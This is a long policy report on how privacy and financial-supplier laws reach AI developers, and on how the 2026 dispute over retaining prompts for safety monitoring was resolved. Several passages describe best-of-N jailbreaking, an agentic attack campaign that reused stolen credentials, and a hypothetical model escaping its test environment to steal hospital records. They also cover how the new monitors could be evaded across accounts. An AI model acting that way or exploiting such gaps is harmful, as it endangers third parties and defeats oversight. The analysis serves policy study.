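If the pupils are under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) may apply too. The operator of an online service for children must obtain written assurances that its suppliers will keep the data confidential and secure. Amendments with a compliance deadline of April 2026 also forbid operators from keeping children's data indefinitely. When the FTC adopted the amendments, it said that disclosing children's data to another company to train AI is not integral to a service, so the operator needs separate parental consent. A developer that wanted to train on children's conversations would need the operator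 to get the parents' consent first.

California goes further because its privacy agency can fine the supplier as well as the business. The contract must state the purposes for which the supplier may use the data, forbid it to sell the data, and let the business stop unauthorised use. Without a compliant contract, the developer does not count as a service provider, and the shop may have to treat sending it customers' messages as selling their data. The law exempts medical information that HIPAA covers, so it would add little for the American hospital.

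California's regulations are also more generous to suppliers than the GDPR. A service provider may use the data to improve the services it provides to the business, even if the contract does not mention this, as long as it does not use the data to perform services for someone else. For example, the regulations let an email marketing company study how people respond to one client's emails and offer the improved service to everyone. A developer could try to argue that model training fits this example, but a model that memorised one shop's customers and revealed them to another shop would clearly break the condition. The default no-training terms at OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter than this rule.

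The regulations also allow a supplier to use the data to detect security incidents and to protect against malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity, even if the contract doesn't provide for it. Much of safety monitoring fits that wording.

### When bank examiners can visit the supplier

American banking regulators expect banks to manage the risks their suppliers pose. Joint guidance from the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies in June 2023 covers the whole relationship, from planning and checks on the supplier to ending the contract. The guidance does not have the force of law, but examiners can criticise a bank for weak oversight. A bank that uses the software firm's assistant would have to ask what happens if the developer withdraws a model, and whether the firm could switch to another.

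The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets regulators directly examine certain services that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must also notify its regulator of the arrangement within 30 days. The services include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and statistical work "or similar functions". Congress had cheque-sorting companies in mind, but using a model to summarise loan files or answer account holders is arguably clerical work too.

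Regulators have used these powers on large technology suppliers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia. In 2013 regulators reached a formal agreement with Jack Henry, a bank software company, over weaknesses in its disaster recovery. Regulators do not publish a list of the suppliers they examine, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI developer is among them.

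Some duties apply without an examination. Since 2022, a supplier that performs services covered by the Act has had to tell its bank customers as soon as possible about a computer-security incident that has seriously disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is likely to. This rule would probably apply if an attack took down the developer's API for a day, but it would not apply if the developer's model broke into an unrelated company while the API ran normally.

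The examiners' power over suppliers covers only those that serve banks. The regulator of credit unions, which are member-owned lenders, has lacked the same authority since a temporary grant lapsed at the end of 2001. Banks also have influence as buyers, and American banks had a part in the 2026 redesign of safety monitoring.

### Designation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025 and is meant to keep banks, insurers and investment firms running when their technology fails. It can affect any supplier through its contracts with these firms. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and must require the supplier to cooperate in the bank's most demanding penetration tests.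 A German bank could not rely on OpenAI's standard processing agreement for such a service, because that agreement allows no more than one audit a year.

DORA also lets the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. According to the securities authority, ESMA, in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the process starts with financial firms' registers of their technology contracts. The authorities then assess how important a supplier is to the financial system, whether it supports critical functions, and how easily firms could replace it. The supplier can object before the authorities decide.

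The authorities announced the first 19 designations on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's European cloud companies, as well as Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, the data centre operator Equinix and the telecoms company Orange. No company that mainly develops AI models is on it. Google comes closest because it trains Gemini, but its designation names Google Cloud EMEA and concerns that company's services to financial firms.

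Designation may still cover some use of a developer's model. If a bank buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Amazon processes the prompts, and the overseers can examine Amazon. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) lists incident reporting, subcontracting and security among the procedures the overseers assess. They could ask how Amazon would keep the bank's service running if Anthropic withdrew the model, but they would have no power over how Anthropic trained it.

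At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation under DORA in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, a joint director of DORA oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, and one possible reason to do so is that banks may prefer a supplier that regulators already watch. The officials gave no timetable, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was on the list.

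A designated supplier has a lead overseer, one of the three authorities, which can demand documents, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The overseer can't fine a supplier for refusing, so the threat still comes through the supplier's customers. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service.

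The overseer can penalise a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about recommendations. Article 35, as reproduced by Springlex (2022), an online edition of EU law, sets a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year. The penalty can run for at most six months, so the maximum total is about 1 per cent of half a year's turnover. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, that would be roughly $163 million.

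Location complicates enforcement. Some companies on the list are European subsidiaries, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations, and others are American parents, such as IBM. DORA bars financial firms from using a designated supplier based outside the EU unless the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Even so, Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A developer whose engineers and model weights are in California would raise the same problem.

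### Designation in the United Kingdom

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the regional cloud companies of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and Oracle's British one, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Wraight (2026) reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the government expects the total to remain small.

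In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence on possible designations (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The committee had also accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). By late November the Treasury had met the committee's request for cloud providers but not for AI providers.

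A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53 per cent of British financial firms' high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm's business (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure covers all third-party AI, so it does not show how many of these systems depend on a frontier developer. New rules in the Bank of England's *PS7/26* (2026) should provide better evidence, because they require banks to identify and report their material supplier arrangements. Crowe, in *PS7/26 requirements*, expects the regulators to use these reports when they recommend suppliers for designation.

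UK designation brings more detailed duties than EU designation. A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. The rulebook published by the Bank of England (2024) also requires scenario testing, which checks whether the supplier could keep a critical service going through a severe disruption. The supplier must rehearse its incident management plan, assess its own compliance and report incidents to the regulators. Thomas, in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, describes the incident reports as phased, so the supplier need not wait until it understands the whole problem. The regulators can also commission a review by an outside expert.

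The UK regulators cannot fine a designated supplier for breaking these rules. They can censure it publicly, or restrict or prohibit its services to financial firms. For a cloud company with many British banks as customers, a ban would be far more serious than a fine, but it would be hard to impose because it would also harm the banks that the regime exists to protect. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

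Oversight covers only the systemic services that the supplier provides to the financial sector. If the Treasury designated OpenAI, the regulators could test whether banks would still have service if a data centre failed, and whether an intruder could reach banks' data. Oversight would not usually cover OpenAI's tests of unreleased models, or a model's usefulness to someone attacking a hospital. Whether regulators should extend designation to AI developers therefore depends partly on which hazards they want to control.

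### South Korea's distinction between API use and self-hosting

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act applies across the economy. A company that entrusts personal data to a supplier must put the terms in writing, disclose who the supplier is and supervise it. The supplier needs the company's consent to subcontract the work. It has legal duties of its own, so the Personal Information Protection Commission can act against it directly, much as a European authority can act against a processor.

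In August 2025 the commission published guidance on generative AI that separates organisations by how they obtain their model. An organisation that uses a hosted model through an API should make sure that the developer's contract and terms limit what the developer does with the data, require adequate security and cover transfers of data abroad. An organisation that adapts a downloaded open-weight model has to consider the source of the model's training data and the legal basis for any further training. The guidance puts organisations that train their own model from scratch in a separate group, responsible for the whole process.

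If a clinic in Seoul bought the booking assistant, the software firm would have to disclose the American developer as a supplier and account for the transfer of patients' messages to the United States. If the firm then switched the assistant to downloaded weights hosted on Korean servers, the transfer would end and the developer would no longer be a supplier. The firm would have to investigate the model's training data on its own, with no contract entitling it to answers.

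## Which uses of a model fall outside these rules?

If the Seoul clinic's software firm switched to downloaded weights, the developer would lose its duties, but someone would still have to protect the patients' messages. In most gaps in the indirect route, the duty similarly passes to another company, which may be unable to change the model. The duty disappears only when the work involves no customer's personal data.

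### Buying the model from a cloud company

If the software firm buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS runs the model. AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore never receives the German patient's message. Amazon replaces Anthropic as the sub-processor and is the business associate for the American hospital. Anthropic tells customers that its HIPAA agreement does not apply to services they buy through an outside cloud company.

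Other cloud products work differently. The table draws on AWS's *Data retention*, AWS's comparison of its two Claude products, Google Cloud's abuse monitoring policy as of August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* and Microsoft's privacy documentation.

| Product | Who processes the prompts | Does the developer receive them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic and Amazon | Yes |
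| Claude managed by Google Cloud | Google | Yes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as a condition of use; Google states no such condition for other Claude models |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes |
| GPT in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No |

Microsoft's two rows have opposite answers because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and its employees review suspected abuse. Anthropic runs Claude even on Microsoft's machines, and Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who says a client, a big Dutch bank, does not allow Claude through Foundry for this reason. That is one online comment about an unnamed bank, but the concern makes sense, since the bank would have to vet Anthropic as well as Microsoft.

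If the American hospital's software firm chose Claude Platform on AWS by mistake, Anthropic would become a business associate without the contract that HIPAA requires. AWS excludes that product from its compliance programmes, including the one for HIPAA, and Anthropic's HIPAA-ready programme is not available on it either. AWS directs customers who need HIPAA coverage to Bedrock.

Google's condition for Fable 5 raises a similar problem, because a hospital that accepted it would be sending patients' messages to Anthropic outside Anthropic's own HIPAA agreement. Before switching the model on, the hospital would need Google to confirm in writing that it had bound Anthropic as a subcontractor.

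Patients probably lose little protection against leaks when a hospital uses Claude through Bedrock, because Amazon can encrypt data, delete logs and report breaches as well as Anthropic can. Amazon is less able to deal with the model's behaviour, because it can filter prompts or stop selling a model but did not train Claude. If the German hospital asked how often Claude confuses two patients, Amazon would have the legal duty to help, but Anthropic would be better able to answer.

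Anthropic also has some influence over data it never receives. It makes human review a condition of access to its newest models, so Amazon stores traffic to those models for up to 30 days, and Amazon staff may read it.

### Running downloaded weights

When the software firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer is neither a processor nor a business associate, and it receives no card numbers. The firm takes over encryption, access controls, deletion and breach reports. For the German hospital, someone would also have to check whether the model was trained unlawfully, as the EDPB expects of deployers.

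Prompts go to whoever hosts the model, whatever the developer's nationality. If the American hospital's assistant ran on a Chinese open-weight model on a server in Ohio, the patients' messages would stay in Ohio. If the firm instead used the Chinese company's hosted API, that company would receive the messages and would be a business associate under HIPAA, although HHS might struggle to enforce a fine against it.

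A firm without suitable hardware can rent a model with published weights from a host, which takes on the supplier's duties. Microsoft, for example, acts as the data processor when it hosts other companies' models from its catalogue through an API, and it refers customers to each model's licence for the developer's responsibilities. A developer that publishes weights can therefore use its licence to set most of its obligations to the people who use them.

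The developer's safety monitoring also stops when a firm downloads the weights and runs the model itself. On a hosted service, the developer's classifiers can flag a user who asks for help with malware, but a firm running the model itself decides whether anyone checks for such requests. The GDPR and HIPAA would require the firm to protect patients' records from a malicious user, but neither would require it to notice that the user was planning an attack on someone else.

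### Removing identities before sending

A firm can also keep using the hosted model but remove details that identify patients before sending it their data. Under HIPAA, a developer is not a business associate if the only health information it receives meets either de-identification standard. Similarly, replacing card numbers with payment tokens can take the developer outside PCI DSS.

The GDPR is stricter. It does not cover anonymous data, but data in which a code replaces the name are still personal data for the hospital that holds the key. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in September 2025 that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Relying on this ruling would be risky for a developer working on the hospital's behalf, and the Council's proposed changes to the GDPR would keep processors bound in every case.

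The software firm could design much of the booking assistant this way. Its server could send the model "patient 7" and "slot 3" instead of a name and a date, then translate the model's request back into a real appointment. Using slot numbers would also address HIPAA's rule that exact dates count as identifiers.

Free text is much harder to de-identify. A mother might write that her daughter is the girl who collapsed at the school sports day last week, and many people in the town could identify the patient without a name. A filter that caught 99% of such messages would still let through 100 in every 10,000, and the developer would be a business associate for those.

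A careful firm would therefore sign the agreement anyway and use the filter to limit the damage from a leak. De-identification is a more reliable way to fall outside the rules when the hospital controls all the text. For example, the hospital could ask a model which age groups miss the most appointments by sending only a table of totals, as long as no group was so small that it pointed to one person.

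### Code, science and other work without personal data

A programmer who asks a model to repair a sorting routine sends no personal data, and neither does a chemist who asks about a reaction. The GDPR still covers the programmer's own account details, for which the model's developer is a controller, but it does not cover the code. The customer can negotiate a confidentiality clause, but would have to enforce it without help from a data protection authority or HHS.

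Companies can easily overestimate how much of their work is free of personal data. A code repository usually records the names and email addresses of the people who changed it, and programmers sometimes test software on a copy of the live customer database. A coding agent that opens those files sends personal data to the AI developer, even if the programmer didn't intend it.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation because one model serves many uses with different risks. It recommends rules aimed at uses and their impact. The risks it lists for coding assistance include security vulnerabilities and lower code quality.

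Data protection law partly fits their recommendation, because it also applies according to how a model is used. But it distinguishes uses by the kind of data involved, so it treats a request for working malware that contains no personal data the same as the question about the sorting routine. This gap matters most for safety leverage, because it includes some of the most dangerous requests a person can make of a model.

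### Personal accounts

Anthropic's HIPAA agreement excludes its consumer plans and its Team plan, according to Strac, a data security vendor. Strac says any use of these plans with protected health information violates HIPAA. That is true for a hospital's staff, but a patient who types in her own test results does not violate HIPAA, because the law does not apply to her.

When a receptionist pastes a patient's letter into a personal chatbot account, the hospital bears most of the consequences under HIPAA, and the developer may have no HIPAA duties. The hospital has to treat the disclosure as a breach, and normally notify the patient, unless it can show a low probability that the information has been compromised.

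Under the GDPR, the developer is normally the controller of the personal data in a personal chat, whatever its terms of use forbid, so it has more duties than it would have as a processor.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's data security standard, does not apply to people handling their own cards. If a shop assistant typed a customer's card number into ChatGPT, the shop would be accountable to its bank, which has no contract with OpenAI.

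### Models the developer keeps to itself

Developers also test unreleased models and use them for their own programming and research. No customer sends these models anything, so no processing agreement or business associate agreement applies. The developer is still a controller for personal data in its employees' prompts, and for any customer conversations it uses in tests without the customer's instructions.

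None of these duties depends on what the model can do. If the developer found that an unreleased model could break into a power company's network, the GDPR, HIPAA and PCI DSS would not require it to tell anyone, restrict the model or run another test.

Suppose the model then escaped from its test environment, broke into the American hospital's systems and copied patients' records. The developer would hold protected health information, but not on the hospital's behalf, so it would not be a business associate. HIPAA would require the hospital to notify the patients.

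If the model had copied the German hospital's records, the hospital would normally have to notify its data protection authority. The authority could also investigate the developer, which would struggle to show a legal basis for holding the records. That investigation would come after the break-in and would concern the records, not the model's ability to take them.

### How much use the rules cover

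No published figure gives the share of model use that these rules cover, but Anthropic's revenue allows a rough estimate. 龙 reported that 47 per cent of it, about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google in 2025. Consumers account for roughly 20 per cent. If both shares apply to the same year and no consumer plans were sold through Amazon or Google, about a third of revenue came from businesses that bought directly from Anthropic.

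The true share for which Anthropic processes business customers' data could be higher, because the cloud companies also collect payment from some customers who contract directly with Anthropic. But much of that work may be coding and other tasks that involve little personal data. The split may also have changed since then. In Rijo's figures, revenue for the first half of 2026 is about three and a half times the total for 2025, and Anthropic now sells Claude Platform on AWS, for which it processes the data itself.

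The same calculation would not work for OpenAI because, as Axios explained, it counts partner sales differently. Revenue also does not reflect most use of downloaded weights, because a developer may earn nothing when someone runs them.

The table shows the developer's position for each use. It covers customers' data and the developer's own use, but not the GDPR duties that every developer has for its training data.

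| Use | GDPR | HIPAA | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business API bought from the developer | Processor | Business associate if health data arrive | In scope if card numbers arrive |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | No duties; Amazon is the processor | No duties; Amazon is the business associate | Amazon's systems are in scope, not the developer's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Processor | Business associate if health data arrive, but no agreement is available | In scope if card numbers arrive |
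| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Processor | Business associate if health data arrive; the customer should confirm that an agreement applies | In scope if card numbers arrive |
| Open-weight model run by the deployer | No duties; the deployer has them | No duties; the deployer has them | Only the deployer's systems are in scope |
| Data stripped of identity before sending | No duties if the data are anonymous; probably still a processor if they are only coded | No duties if the data meet either standard | Out of scope for handling card data if only tokens arrive |
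| Code or science without personal data | Controller for account details only | No duties | Possibly in scope if an agent can reach payment systems |
| Personal account | Controller | Usually no duties | Usually no duties for chats; in scope for OpenAI's payment pages |
| Developer's own use of unreleased models | Controller for any personal data it uses | No duties | No duties unless it uses card data |

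## What happened when safety monitoring clashed with zero data retention?

Hospitals and banks like zero data retention because a developer can't leak text it no longer holds, or hand it to a court. But a developer that discards each prompt after answering can't compare one request with another. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its strongest models were too risky to offer without such comparisons. Customers objected, and within three months Anthropic announced a different design.

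Zero data retention always had exceptions. Anthropic does not apply it to beta products or to its Max plan unless it has agreed otherwise, and some features, including file uploads, override it. On Bedrock, data may still be kept for safety review even when a customer tells the API not to store a response. AWS directs customers who need a guarantee to a separate setting. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals too, since a promise about prompts does not necessarily cover them.

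Safety monitoring continues under zero data retention, but classifiers can check only one request at a time. This works for a request that is plainly dangerous by itself but works badly for an attack spread over several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or which security tools might detect it. Each question could come from an ordinary security researcher.

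### Anthropic's June policy

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that the company would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

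Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines the models subject to this rule as those whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. The rule also applies when customers buy these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. Older Claude models kept their existing terms.

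The policy affected only organisations with zero data retention, not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, or businesses on default settings. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives two main reasons for the policy. The first is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. The second is that espionage and extortion campaigns may also be visible only when a classifier can analyse many requests together.

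There is some evidence for the second reason. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic reported in September, which targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. This is good evidence that real attacks run across sessions, but it doesn't establish that 30 days is the right period, or that the attackers used accounts with zero data retention.

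By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law required it to keep.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated, with no opt-out. A customer could still refuse by staying on an older model, but the hospital may not get to make that choice. Forrester also pointed out that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its own customers had assessed it.

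### How customers responded

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 within days because its lawyers wanted to review the retention rule first, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* reports that Microsoft was concerned staff might accidentally share confidential information, and that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Meanwhile, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its own cloud customers through Foundry. The two decisions are less contradictory than they look, because Foundry customers risk exposing their own secrets rather than Microsoft's.

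Amazon's customers had a particular reason to object, since many had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with Amazon. Before they could use Fable 5, AWS made them change a data retention setting, which InfoQ reported was called "provider_data_share". The setting applied to a whole account and let Amazon pass data to the model's developer. Securosis, a security research firm, accepted that customers are responsible for their own settings but criticised Amazon for introducing this one without warning.

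This first round lasted three days. On 12 June Amazon withdrew both models at Anthropic's request because of a US export control directive unrelated to retention. Amazon's terms were narrower after Fable 5 returned. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon does not share the retained traffic with the developer.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, banks and other regulated firms said that the security case for retaining data made sense but that retention would be difficult for them. When another company starts holding a firm's data, the firm may have to notify all its customers and amend contracts. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so the firms wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own employees.

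In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that the retention policy could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

### OpenAI's preview and Anthropic's change of course

About a week later, OpenAI declined to follow Anthropic. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read them. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that serious misuse may be visible only across multiple interactions, but it rejected Anthropic's solution and observed that some recent model releases had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content.

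The Wall Street Journal saw this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data software company. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. It does not appear to have published the paper or announced a general release by early December.

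On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. The company had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and Anthropic later added Fable 5.2.

The temporary arrangement covers a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The booking assistant serves other organisations' patients, so the software firm would need separate terms from Anthropic to qualify. The arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will again keep all traffic to these models for up to 30 days.

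So for most of the autumn, a group of large organisations could use Anthropic's strongest public models with only the single-request checks that Anthropic had called insufficient in August. The risk may have been modest, since Anthropic chose who was eligible and an established bank is unlikely to use the models for hacking. But Anthropic had cited thefts of corporate customers' credentials as a reason for retention, and a thief could also use credentials stolen from an eligible bank.

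Anthropic released its replacement in late November, and Pogorelec describes it as a public beta. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. The replacement is available on Anthropic's own API platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry is due to follow. Thirty-day retention remains the default for everyone else.

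### How the two designs work

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and encrypts it with its own key. After the model answers a prompt, the prompt and answer go into that storage, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy. An automated system scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as a stolen credential or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

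If the system finds something, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team collects it from storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team looks up the conversation in its own logs. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, Amazon or Google runs the checks and the data stay in that company's systems.

Private Safety Processing also runs automated checks across related requests, with the content stored on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is developing a version that would use its own storage and the customer's encryption keys. When the checks find a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer can choose to share the conversation in an appeal.

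In both designs, the software must read the text to check it. Customer-held keys therefore protect against curious or careless employees at the developer, but the customer still has to trust the automated system and whoever updates it.

| Question | Anthropic's default retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their services | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer; storage at OpenAI is in development |
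| Who holds the keys? | The company storing the text, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer |
| What does the automated check read? | Up to 30 days of traffic | A rolling window of traffic | Related requests |
| Who reviews a flag? | Approved Anthropic staff, or Amazon's on Bedrock | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What can the developer's staff see? | Flagged conversations, except where the cloud company keeps them | No prompts or responses; Anthropic has not detailed any other signal | Category and severity |
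| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Public beta | Previewed in August, with early customers testing it |

Anthropic's system offers customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud company bills for storage.

### What the new checks may miss

An attacker with stolen credentials from five companies could spread an operation across all five accounts. Anthropic argued in September that detection requires comparing data across accounts, but it has not explained how far its system can do this when each customer's logs are stored separately under separate keys. Cloud services divide the data further, because Amazon does not see what happens on Anthropic's own platform. The same division existed under the June policy once Amazon kept the retained traffic to itself.

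Anthropic's staff will also learn less from new kinds of attack. According to Forrester, the June policy was meant partly to catch new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. Under the new system, no Anthropic employee reads the conversations and Anthropic does not train its classifiers on them. Anthropic can still learn from consumer chats and from businesses on default settings, so the loss is probably largest for attacks that occur mainly inside big companies.

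Sending the alert to the customer works well against a rogue employee, an intruder or a misbehaving agent. It works poorly if the customer itself is misusing the model, since the alert then goes to the culprit. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also receives a signal, although it would have to cut off a paying customer based only on a category and a severity score. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to a malicious customer.

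Customers also take on work that they may do badly. The Stack reports that they set their own retention policies for the stored data, so a firm could keep too little data to reveal a slow attack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that someone has to read the alerts. A bank has a team for this, but the small software firm behind the booking assistant might have one engineer who also answers support calls. That firm would also now be storing another copy of patients' messages for monitoring.

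No independent test of either system appears to be public. In August, The Next Web noted that until OpenAI published its white paper, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's system finds patterns without anyone at the company reading the conversations. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes encryption and remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a distant machine is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. The evidence for the June policy is also thin. Anthropic's September announcement mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but gives no count of attacks that retention caught and single-request checks missed.

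### Whose purpose does the monitoring serve?

Under the GDPR, the developer remains a processor if monitoring serves the hospital's purpose, but is a controller for monitoring that serves the developer's own purpose.

OpenAI has tried to settle this in its contracts. In its 2024 processing agreement, since replaced, it promised to process data only on the customer's behalf to provide its services, and it defined those services to include "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring". A hospital that signed the agreement had therefore, on paper, asked OpenAI to monitor for abuse. The EDPB does not treat such wording as decisive.

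The wording is arguably accurate. A processor must keep its service secure, and monitoring can reveal that someone has stolen the hospital's credentials. Under the June policy, a customer with zero data retention also had to turn retention on before using a covered model, and doing so looks like an instruction.

The case for treating Anthropic as a controller seems stronger for the June policy, at least for the monitoring that protects outsiders. Anthropic decided, over customers' objections, how long to store the text and who could review it, and both are essential means that only a controller may decide. Anthropic was also worried about someone using its model to attack a third party, which is not the hospital's concern when it books appointments.

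Anthropic's contractual right to keep data after the contract ends, where necessary to combat harmful use, supports the same conclusion. A hospital that has left gains nothing from Anthropic keeping its patients' messages, so that storage is hard to describe as work on the hospital's behalf.

If a data protection authority agreed that Anthropic is a controller for this monitoring, Anthropic would need its own legal basis. Legitimate interest would probably cover ordinary personal data, since preventing cyberattacks is a serious interest and the access controls would help Anthropic in the balancing test. Health data would be harder to justify because they need a further exception under Article 9, and none clearly fits a private company that checks all its traffic for misuse. Anthropic would also have to tell the patients about the monitoring, and the hospital would have to justify disclosing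 their messages to a second controller. No authority or court appears to have decided the point.

Moving the data into the customer's account makes Anthropic look more like a processor, because the customer chooses to store the logs, holds the keys, receives the alerts and decides what to do next. But a company can be a controller without having access to the data. If OpenAI decides what its system searches for and uses the result to suspend customers, it may be deciding the purpose of the check even though no employee reads the data.

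### What the law required, and what customers preferred

Willing reports that regulated firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. This claim is too broad because proprietary data are not necessarily personal data, and the GDPR limits storage to what the purpose requires rather than banning it. The hospital would have to justify the 30 days, but many suppliers keep logs for that long.

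HIPAA is the clearest counterexample. Anthropic's rules for health customers let its HIPAA-ready API and HIPAA-ready Enterprise chat use covered models because both already kept data for the standard period. A workspace with zero data retention got an error message. So the American hospital's software firm could lawfully have sent patients' messages to Fable 5, while a company that handled no health data but had insisted on zero data retention could not use the model.

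Other legal objections were stronger. German secrecy law requires a hospital to bind its outside helpers to confidentiality, and it is hard to apply that requirement to a reviewer in San Francisco who opens a patient's conversation. Professional and financial rules on who may see certain documents raise the same difficulty. Because these rules mainly restrict who reads the text, a system with no human reviewer at the developer could satisfy many customers even though someone still stores everything.

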